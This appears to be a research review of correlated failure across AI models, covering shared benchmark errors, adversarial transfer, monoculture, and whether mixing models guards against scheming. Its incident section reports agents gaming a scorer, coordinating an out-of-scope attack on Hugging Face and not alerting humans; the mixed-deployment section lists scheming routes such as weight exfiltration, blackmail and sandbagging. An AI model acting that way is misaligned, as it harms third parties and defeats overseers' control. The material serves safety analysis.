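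Chen then estimated what β should have been, using statistical models fitted to how often each pair failed together. They predicted about 0.021 to 0.023, or seven or eight problems instead of 17. One explanation is that some problems defeat all the models for a common reason. Suppose that this happens on 5% of problems, and that on the rest each model fails independently 20% of the time. With m models,

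β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵐ.

Each model fails on 24% of problems, including 5% that every model fails on. Three models would therefore all fail on 5.8% of problems, and ten would still all fail on 5.0%. If their failures were fully independent, ten models would all fail on fewer than one problem in a million. Adding models doesn't reduce the shared 5%, just as running ten operating systems doesn't protect against a flaw in the networking library they all use.

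The evidence for such a common cause is weak. The gap between prediction and observation is about ten problems, and a few faulty problems could account for much of that gap, because a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. The result is also sensitive to the statistical method. Chen reports that an earlier version used an unsuitable kind of correlation, which made the observed rate look 32 times higher than predicted, instead of about 2.5 times. The work is a single-author preprint from a company, KAIKAKU, and other researchers have yet to confirm it. Its proof that pairwise figures cannot determine β does not depend on these measurements.

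When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the prediction from pairwise data was accurate for groups of two and became steadily worse as the groups grew. An owner who combines three or four models may therefore lose little by relying on pairwise data, but it is safest to count directly the questions that every model gets wrong.

Multiple-choice tests can understate β because models can guess correctly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 questions correctly. If all 52 guessed independently among four options, the chance that every one would miss a given question is 0.75⁵², or about three in ten million. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model in the comparison failed the same 10 of 79 questions, a β of 0.127. Five AI judges graded those answers, so shared errors among the judges may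 have affected the figure. Most real work does not involve choosing among given options, so a customer should give more weight to tests that require written answers.

### Can ordinary writing reveal which models fail together?

Comparing models on thousands of graded questions takes effort, and an owner may not have graded questions for their task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from how models write. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared all 703 pairs of models.

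Their measure uses file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when the program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

For example, if two responses compress to 900 and 1,000 bytes separately and to 1,600 bytes together, the distance is (1,600 − 900) / 1,000 = 0.7. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes of each response, then removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions explained. The remainder reflected how the text was organised, not just how often each character appeared.

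They then tested the models on ten separate families of benchmarks and counted how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer. They estimated how often this would happen by chance from the wrong answers the other 36 models gave to each question. This method accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, which the studies by Kim and Goel and their colleagues did not do.

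Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer failures. The correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after they controlled for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten families of benchmarks.

A correlation of this size is weak for predicting any one pair. Its square is about 0.05, so the measure accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in how pairs ranked, after allowing for the other factors. The difference is clearer in averages over many pairs. On a scale where 0 means chance, shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 48% lower, at 0.086, among those that wrote least alike. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. An owner could use the measure to shortlist models, but would then have to test them together.

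Similarity in meaning between two models' responses poorly predicted whether the models failed together. Shared failure was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among those furthest apart. Finding different ideas in a few responses from two models therefore tells an owner little about whether they fail together.

The study observed existing models and did not test whether choosing models that write differently produces a more reliable group. It also compared models only in pairs, so it can't show how often all the models in a group are wrong at the same time.

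### How many inputs does it take to defeat a group?

The measurements so far concern ordinary questions, but an attacker looks for inputs that make models fail. An attack transfers if an input made to defeat one model also defeats another. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues observed this in 2014, and Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attacks also transfer between language models trained to refuse harmful requests.

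A transfer rate describes how far a single input spreads. An attacker who wants to defeat many models can use several inputs, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure called systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR. For a chosen share of a group of models,

SAR = (fewest distinct inputs that together defeat that share) / (number of models in the group).

Suppose an attacker wants to defeat eight of ten models. If one input defeats five of them and another defeats three more, SAR is 2/10 = 0.2. If every input works on only one model, the attacker needs eight inputs, and SAR is 0.8. If no set of inputs can defeat the chosen share, SAR is 1 by definition. A low value means the models share weaknesses.

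SAR reflects more than diversity, because it also rises when individual models are harder to defeat. Its values aren't directly comparable between groups of different sizes either. The attacker always needs at least one input, so the lowest possible value is 1/6 for six models and 1/8 for eight.

Finding the smallest set of inputs is generally too slow, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues approximated it. They searched for an input that defeats many models, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. This can use more inputs than necessary. For eight models, the estimate could be up to about three times the true value even if every search found the best input available. A search may also miss inputs that a better attacker would find, so a high SAR is not a guarantee.

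The researchers first tried the measure on three groups of twenty small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Programs in the first group differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Those in the second also differed in their training data and methods, and those in the third had different architectures as well. The third group had a clearly higher SAR than the others, and still did when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images. Diversity may not be the only reason, because sixteen of the third group's programs were convolutional networks, which suit images, and the other groups had none. The programs in the third group may therefore also have been harder to defeat individually.

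### Training on one teacher makes a group easier to attack

The researchers tested the effect of distillation by training all twenty programs from the varied group on one teacher program's labels for 240,000 images of digits. Afterwards, an attacker needed fewer distinct inputs to defeat 85% of the group. Attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before, so the group had become easier to defeat because its programs shared more weaknesses.

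The researchers then turned to language models. One group consisted of five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other of eight models from five providers. They trained each group on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they took 100 harmful requests and estimated how many distinct inputs an attacker would need, on average, to make every model in the group comply:

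| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In a separate experiment, the researchers studied eight models that other people had trained on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. This experiment is weaker evidence, because the researchers selected the harmful requests separately for the original models and their descendants.

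Both groups became easier to attack at each stage. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 had the larger effect on the group of eight and Opus 4.6 on the group of six. Before either round of training, an attacker who wanted to defeat only half of the six models needed 1.22 inputs on average, so even the original models shared many weaknesses. After both rounds, the attacker needed 1.01, so a single input was almost always enough.

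Some of the decline could have come from individual models becoming weaker, since further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a third group, of ten small models, SAR fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1, while individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. This suggests that the models also came to share more weaknesses, although the comparison is rough because the two percentages measure different things.

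The experiments also compared each group with itself before and after training, so they don't show how much of the change came from sharing a teacher and how much came from the extra training. To separate the two, researchers could train one group on text from a single teacher and an identical group on the same amount of text from several teachers, and compare how many inputs each group withstands.

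## What happens when one AI model runs in many places?

Copies of one model can fail together in three ways. They may share a flaw and receive the same input, for example when many firms give the model the same misleading document. The developer may release an update that changes every copy. If the copies are agents that can use tools and send messages, one agent's behaviour may also influence the others.

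An investigator could tell these routes apart by looking at who failed, when and after what:

| Route | What the records would show | An experiment that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw, same input | Only copies that received the input fail | An isolated copy fails on the same input |
| Shared update | Failures begin with the new version, on many kinds of input | The old version handles those inputs correctly |
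| Influence between agents | Failures spread from agent to agent along lines of contact | Copies behave well when they cannot exchange messages |

Economists who study financial crises similarly distinguish common exposure, when one shock hits many banks directly, from contagion, when trouble at one bank spreads to others. Real failures can combine routes, as in the CrowdStrike outage, when an update triggered a flaw that every sensor already had.

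### When every employer uses the same model

Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects 20% of them. If the employers' decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the employers all use one model with the same criteria, all ten reject the same 20%.

The first figure is too low for real employers, because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose a tenth of applicants are poorly qualified, and each employer rejects 90% of these and about 12% of the rest, which keeps the overall rejection rate at 20%. Even if no employer knows what the others decided, about 3.5% of applicants will be rejected by all ten (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰), and nearly all of them will be poorly qualified. If the employers shared a model with the same error rates, all ten would reject the same 20% of applicants, more than half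 of them qualified. A qualified person wrongly rejected by one employer has a good chance with the next if the employers decide separately, but a shared model would reject that person again.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined this problem in *Picking on the same person* (2022). *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and a later study as evidence that shared model families produce similar outcomes across many decision-makers. Employers who buy different models may avoid only part of the problem, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies misjudged résumés in similar ways.

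Employers can lose from a shared model too. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that when everyone adopts the same algorithm, overall results can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before.

A small example shows how. Two firms each have one vacancy, and one applicant is outstanding while the rest are equally good. Each firm's own staff recognise the outstanding applicant 80% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff. An algorithm does so 90% of the time, but it gives both firms the same answer. If both firms make an offer, the applicant is equally likely to accept either. A firm's chance of hiring this person is then:

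| | Other firm relies on its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm relies on its staff | 48% | 44% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant then falls to 45%, from 48% when both relied on their staff. The chance that either firm hires the applicant falls from 96% to 90%, because both firms now miss the applicant in the same cases.

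The harm depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it were right 97% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. But neither firm can discover the harm by testing the algorithm in isolation, because the test would correctly show that it is more accurate than the staff.

### Trading agents that read the same commentary

Ross and colleagues tested whether similar behaviour among language models could destabilise a market. They first asked seven models how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied in recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. Trading in response to this gap tends to correct the price, so they removed that part of each decision and compared what remained.

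If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel out when many agents trade. If each has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. With these values, averaging eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

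More capable models behaved more alike. Across the 21 possible pairs, average capability strongly predicted the correlation, while having the same provider was not a significant predictor. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

This fits the finding that accurate models share more errors, but the evidence about providers is limited. The list has no more than two models from any company, so at most three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the comparison contains less information than 21 independent observations would.

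The researchers next simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

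In ordinary conditions, replacing more of the noise traders with language models made the tracking error smaller. The models received an estimate of the asset's value and traded towards it. Their similarity helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. If the price is 100 and the estimate is 120, an agent should buy. An agent that believes the commentary will put the value at about 92 to 96 and sell. With only language models trading, the tracking error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 68%. When the commentary was mixed and inconsistent instead, all three traded in the right direction every time.

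Of the three routes, this is mainly the one in which agents with the same weakness receive the same input. The agents sent each other no messages, but each could see the price, which the others' orders had moved.

The effect is weaker evidence about monoculture than its size suggests, because the noise traders in the baseline do not read commentary and so could not be misled by it. A varied group of human traders who all read the same eight warnings might also have sold. To isolate the effect of using one model, researchers would have to compare a market of identical agents with a market of different agents that read the same commentary, but Ross and colleagues ran each model separately. They acknowledge that real markets have many assets and participants who adapt, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

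One proposal is for regulators to audit how much deployed models behave alike, as financial regulators already monitor risks that many institutions share. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 offers little guidance about relying on a few models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but their chapters on systemic risks cover only the labour market and human autonomy. This does not imply that they consider the risk small. They limited the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and reliance on a few models could cause harm even if the models stopped improving.

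### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

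In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. The 500 million figure covers the whole service, so fewer people probably encountered the update during the three days it was available.

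The behaviour began with a new version, and OpenAI responded by restoring an old one, which is consistent with a shared update causing the problem. No attacker had to find a special input, and the copies did not need to communicate.

People notice a crashed computer immediately, but they may like a flattering answer, so the ratings that had pushed the model towards flattery were a poor way to detect it. Releasing the update to a small group first, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules, would have helped only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy directly in that group.

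### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved all three elements of a shared failure: copies of one model, similar tasks and messages between agents. It began with an OpenAI test of hacking skills that used tens of thousands of agents. Some of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most tests. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service they all used.

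OpenAI later let researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

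The two accounts differ somewhat about the agents' motive. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an attempt to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

Some of the similarity in their behaviour probably came from shared training. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In training, some agents had improvised ways to communicate, and their rewards reinforced the habit. During the test, agents set up a message board, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, created the main one. Two agents also separately thought of personal mailboxes.

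The agents also had difficult tasks in common. Tasks that no model has ever solved made up 22% of the test (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the discussions. A copy with the same weights but an easy task might therefore have behaved quite differently.

Other evidence suggests that the agents influenced one another. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in activity against Hugging Face before one of them confirmed a useful weakness there. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that came from this agent, sometimes through intermediaries. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test after others pressed them to run risky experiments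 for the group.

Agents could also restrain each other through messages. One agent asked on the board whether it should e-mail the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped the plan.

### Did the other 500 agents refuse?

About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, but the records suggest that the other 500 copies did not all decide against it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, so at most 53 of the 500 non-participants came from this group. The others had spent less time on the board by then, and some may not have been running during the attack.

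Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused outright. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued in other ways. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, and then joined in.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. An owner should not, then, count on some copies to report others' misconduct. If copies share a tendency to stay silent, adding more of them provides little extra oversight.

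Even so, the agents took on different roles, disagreed, and sometimes disrupted one another's work. They had the same weights but made different decisions because their tasks and histories gave them different inputs. But agents that had been on the board for hours participated at a high rate, which shows that this variety gave little protection once they were in contact.

Researchers cannot tell from the incident how much of that participation came from shared weights and how much from the messages, because nearly all the agents had both. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined too, so the effect was not confined to one model, but the same company had trained both models. Researchers could separate the causes by running the same tasks with and without a message board, then replacing some of the agents with models from other developers. Wijk and colleagues could not run even the first part of this experiment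 on the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

A related weakness in the method is that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records, because there were far too many to read. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand, but the broad counts are still more reliable than the classifications of motives.

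The test also differed from ordinary use because OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In its preliminary experiments afterwards, agents with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products were over a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do this, but it shows that a large group of agents can coordinate in ways their owner did not intend.

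### Repairing every copy at once

An important advantage of running one model everywhere is that its developer can correct every hosted copy at once. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update centrally, so users didn't have to fix anything. If five developers' models had all become sycophantic, each developer would have had to find and fix its own fault. With a single model, everyone can also benefit when one customer reports a problem.

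OpenAI used the same central control after the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the internal model's family had stopped, and two days later the company stopped training and using the model and others derived from it. But central repair requires the developer to know where every version is running, and the first shutdown had missed a little-used version, which staff found and stopped only on 29 July.

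It also requires someone to notice the problem and decide to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board in an earlier run of the same test, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, a week after it had ended, so being able to stop every copy at once did not help Hugging Face during the attack.

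Concentrating on one model also allows more thorough testing. In Anderson's reliability model, a system's failure rate is inversely proportional to the time spent testing it. If an owner divides a fixed testing budget equally among five AI models instead of spending it all on one, each model fails five times as often, so there are 25 times as many failures in all. Each failure affects only a fifth of the copies, so the average loss is five times higher.

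That is the extreme case, in which the owner does all the testing. Developers and other customers also test popular models, so dividing the owner's budget would usually make much less difference.

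## Would mixing AI models make a deployment safer?

Using different models might protect against scheming as well as shared mistakes. AI safety researchers worry that a model could scheme, meaning that it deliberately works against its operators while appearing to cooperate. If one company's model were scheming and another's were not, a deployer using both would still have some systems it could trust.

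### All trustworthy or all untrustworthy

A large employer can assume that most of its staff are loyal. In the LessWrong post *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is quoted as guessing that fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies. Copies of one model have the same weights, so he expects either all or none of them to be scheming. If all of them are, security methods that rely on a loyal majority would fail. All-or-none is only an approximation, because bad tendencies might also arise in some running copies and spread to others, as Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out.

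Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, extended the idea from one company's copies to most of the world's advanced AI. He gave several reasons to expect these systems to be alike:

- Training an advanced model will cost far more than running it, so developers will run many copies instead of training a new model for each job.
- Most organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license an existing model than to train a rival.
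- Those that do train rivals will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive.
- Developers will use their current models to help build the next ones, which are then likely to be about as trustworthy.

If so, trustworthy and untrustworthy systems would rarely exist at the same time. Untrustworthy ones could coordinate easily and wait until they could succeed together, so people might get no warning. Much would therefore depend on whether the first advanced system was trustworthy.

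In the comments on the post, one critic asked how the systems would be alike, since developers might use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on different data, which could affect how trustworthy the models are. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning mostly directs a general model to a task and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do what its users want. The critic added that people are built alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each has the goal of getting something for itself. Another commenter thought that a competitor might copy the training method but skimp on safety.

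Solutions to the same problem are sometimes similar and sometimes different. Enemies in the Second World War designed very similar fighter planes. But the Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb because nobody was sure which would work, and both did.

Several companies have since trained their own leading models, so organisations have more choice than Hubinger's argument might suggest. The models still share much of their data and many of their methods. Researchers have measured how often they give the same wrong answers, but nobody has measured in a comparable way whether they would scheme on the same occasions.

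### Would different models collude?

A mixed fleet gives less protection if its untrustworthy models work together. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that designers can prevent this, and repeated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
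| There are few systems | There are many |
| A plot works with only some of them | It fails unless all take part |
| They have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any system can send messages to any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes single decisions and sees little |
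| They all know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge |

Drexler thinks designers would often choose the conditions on the right anyway. For example, a company that wants good answers might have several different systems propose solutions and several others look for faults in them. Suppose a plot needs every system to join, and each joins with 90% probability, independently of the others. Two systems will both join 81% of the time, but twenty will all join only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

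Critics dispute that the systems would act independently. If twenty systems much more intelligent than people could all gain by cooperating, each might predict that the others would join, and join for that reason. Drexler replies that he denies only that collusion is inevitable, so an example of systems that would collude does not refute him. This is a fair answer to the general claim, but it does little to help a deployer, who needs to know whether a particular set of systems would collude.

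Adding more systems helps only if a plot needs all of them. Dictators often keep their inner circle small because a larger one makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. The many agents that attacked Hugging Face were similar, could message one another freely and could see one another's work, so their behaviour is a poor test of Drexler's proposal, which would have removed most of those conditions.

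### A model of a mixed fleet

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* uses a simple model to compare running only the most trusted type of AI with running several types. Let s be the share of the fleet that is working against its operators. The danger, meaning the probability of a catastrophe, is

danger = s^η.

The exponent η determines how danger grows with s. If η is greater than 1, most of the danger arises when nearly the whole fleet is untrustworthy. If η is 1, danger is proportional to s. If η is less than 1, even a small untrustworthy share is very dangerous.

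There are ten types of AI model. There is a 20% chance that all of them scheme, a 20% chance that none do, and a 60% chance of an intermediate state. In the intermediate state, each type schemes independently, with a probability of 10% for the most trusted type and 20% for each of the other nine.

In the intermediate state, if the deployer runs only the most trusted type, s is 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, so the danger is 10% whatever η is. If the deployer runs all ten types in equal shares, about two of them will be untrustworthy on average. There is an 88% chance that at least one is untrustworthy, but only about a one in 20 million chance that all ten are. If exactly two are untrustworthy, s is 0.2, and the danger is 0.03% for η = 5 but 45% for η = 0.5.

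Averaging over every possible number of untrustworthy types gives the middle column below. The last column also includes the states in which all or none of the types scheme:

| Fleet | Danger in the intermediate state | Danger overall |
|---|---|---|
| Most trusted type alone, any η | 10% | 26% |
| Ten equal shares, η = 5 | 0.25% | 20% |
| Ten equal shares, η = 1.5 | 9.6% | 26% |
| Ten equal shares, η = 1 | 19% | 31% |
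| Ten equal shares, η = 0.5 | 40% | 44% |

With these numbers, mixing in equal shares helps only if η is greater than about 1.5. The threshold is above 1 because the nine added types are less trustworthy than the first. Even when η is 5, mixing reduces the overall danger only from 26% to 20%, because it has no effect in the state where every type schemes.

### Which dangers resemble which exponent?

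η can be interpreted as the number of agents it takes to cause the harm. Suppose a large fleet can take an irreversible step only if three agents, chosen at random, all approve it. The chance that all three are untrustworthy is s³, so η is 3. If any one of the three could take the step alone, the danger would be 1 − (1 − s)³, which rises quickly even when s is small. With a fifth of the fleet untrustworthy, the danger is 0.8% if all three must approve and 49% if any one can act alone.

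*The Case for Mixed Deployment* gives examples of each kind:

- Danger is low until nearly all the models scheme if one trustworthy model can spoil the plan. It might point out a hidden flaw in another model's code, or do its best in a test where the others pretend to be less capable than they are.
- Danger is proportional to the untrustworthy share if everything depends on one decision and the operators choose at random which AI makes it.
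- Danger is high even with a few schemers if one can do the damage alone, for example by leaking secrets, copying its own weights to an outside computer, blackmailing someone or corrupting the data that will train later models.

The post concludes that the first kind matters most, but this is its author's judgement. Nobody has measured the exponent η for any of these dangers, and it will differ between dangers even for the same fleet. A trustworthy model can prevent harm only if it notices and reports the problem, and none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

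A commenter on the post suggested that η could be low for weight theft. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's only model is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy model would succeed in stealing its weights 30% of the time. The overall risk is 15%. If the company instead splits the work evenly between a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one, the untrustworthy model has half as many opportunities, but the commenter suspected that this would hardly reduce its chance of success. If that chance fell only to 28%, for example, mixing would nearly double the overall risk.

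### Too much variety can also hurt

The author replaced the post in February 2026 with *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment*, which states that diversity is "not unconditionally good". In the new model, a shared training process produces scheming with probability p, and each variant departs from that outcome with probability ε. If there are many variants and a fully scheming fleet is certain to cause a catastrophe, then

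danger = p(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)ε^η.

Variation makes some variants trustworthy when the shared process has gone wrong, but it makes others untrustworthy when the process has gone right. A little variation reduces the danger, but too much makes it greater than with no variation. For p = 20% and η = 2, the danger is 20% with no variation, 16% with ε = 0.2 and 25% with ε = 0.5.

The post also states that any variety hurts if η is less than 1. Under its formula, this is guaranteed only if p is at most 50%. If p is 90% and η is 0.5, setting ε to 0.4 reduces the danger from 90% to about 76%, because the shared process is usually bad and departures from it are usually improvements. A developer with so little confidence in its training should not deploy the models at all, but the example shows that whether mixing helps depends on p as well as η.

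Anyone using this model must also estimate ε. *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* suggests asking experts how surprised they would be if one model schemed and another did not, comparing how models behave, or calculating the fraction of training steps that two models share. Nobody has shown that any of these methods predicts joint scheming.

### What each practical option separates

A deployer can introduce differences in several ways, and each leaves something shared:

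| Option | What it separates | What often stays shared | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | Weights, developers and their updates | Public training data, common methods | More contracts, testing and security work |
| Different models to write, defend and test software | The model that makes a mistake from the models that look for it | The specification, and flaws common to all the models | Several models and extra checking |
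| Models trained to fail differently | Random choices in training, or the data | Whatever is missing from all the data | Access to training, and often more data |
| Staged release | Old and new versions | Flaws that both versions have | Slower improvements and repairs |
| Fallbacks that use no AI | The whole AI system | Power, networks, instructions and staff | Spare capacity and regular practice |

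Buying from different developers is the simplest way for most customers to mix models. It helps most against an outage, a bad update or a supplier that withdraws its service, since these usually affect one company's models. It is less reliable against errors in the models' answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% had security flaws and the models made broadly the same errors.

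Running several models on every task is also expensive. If success is easy to recognise, a deployer can call the second model only when the first fails. If the first succeeds on 90% of tasks, this takes an average of 1.1 runs per task instead of 2. *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* recommends choosing a second model that is as unlike the first as possible, since a similar model is likely to fail on the same task.

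### Separating building from checking

Software companies increasingly use AI to write programs, defend them and test them for weaknesses. If one model does all three jobs, it may make a mistake, fail to guard against it and then fail to test for it. Ghanem proposes a way to measure the overlap between any two of these jobs. For a builder and a checker,

ρ = (share of cases in which a flaw gets past both) / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on independently planted flaws).

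Suppose the builder introduces a flaw in 10% of programs, and the checker misses 20% of flaws that somebody else planted. If the two failed independently, a flaw would get past both in 2% of programs. If the actual figure is 6%, ρ is 3. The checker then misses 60% of the builder's flaws, three times its miss rate on flaws planted by somebody else.

A high ρ may mean that the two models share blind spots, or that the builder's remaining flaws are hard for any checker to find because a good builder avoids easy mistakes. To find out which, a company could have a second checker examine the same programs. If that checker's ρ is also 3, the flaws are probably hard for any checker to find. If it is close to 1, the second checker is a better match for the builder.

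Nobody has yet measured whether AI systems fail together across all three jobs, so Ghanem calls it a hypothesis. The evidence comes from pairs of AI-written programs and from AI judges that favour models similar to themselves. It supports using different models for building and checking, but doesn't show how much safer the whole process becomes.

Some checkers are not AI models. An analyser that looks for unsafe memory use, or a fuzzer that feeds a program random inputs until it crashes, doesn't share a language model's tendencies. Such tools miss mistakes that only someone who knows the program's purpose would recognise, such as letting one customer read another's orders. They also can't check whether the specification is right, so a person responsible for the system should do that.

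Human reviewers add independence only if their company organises the work well. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Other research found that people relied less on AI when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer, a practice companies can easily adopt.

### Training models to fail differently

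A developer can also try to make its own models fail on different inputs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train k accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The models they study make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

The ideal is to train each model on its own independent dataset. If each has a probability q of misjudging a particular person, all k do so with probability qᵏ. For three models that are each wrong 20% of the time, that is 0.8%. When the models have to share a dataset, the result depends on why they fail:

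- The cause may be randomness in training. If any dataset would lead 20% of random seeds to the wrong decision, three fresh seeds will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time.
- The cause may be the data. If 20% of possible datasets would mislead every seed, all three models will be wrong 20% of the time, and training again on the same data achieves nothing.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a property called replicability guarantees some benefit from fresh random seeds. A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples of data if the seed stays the same. Since the sample hardly affects the result, the seed must cause most of the uncertainty about a person's outcome, and a developer can vary outcomes by choosing a new seed for each model.

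They also prove that more data is sometimes necessary. If a group of qualified applicants makes up one in a thousand people, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to about 0.7%. Reducing it to one in a million takes nearly 14,000 people.

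These results are theorems about simple classifiers, not experiments on language models. A developer can still run a practical check by training several small models with new seeds and several with new data, then seeing which change makes the models fail together less often.

For large models, *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* recommends introducing differences late in training, because repeating the earliest stage for every variant would be too expensive. A developer can train one base model and then refine copies of it with different goals or written principles. But every copy will inherit the base model's flaws unless later training removes them, so the cheapest differences may do little about the most important flaws.

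### Staged release and fallbacks

Staged release, which CrowdStrike now uses for its detection rules, is diversity in time, because the old and new versions run side by side for a while. Suppose the stages cover 1%, then 10%, then 100% of users, and staff notice and stop a bad update with a probability of 80% during each of the first two stages. The share of users who receive it will average

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100% = 6.4%.

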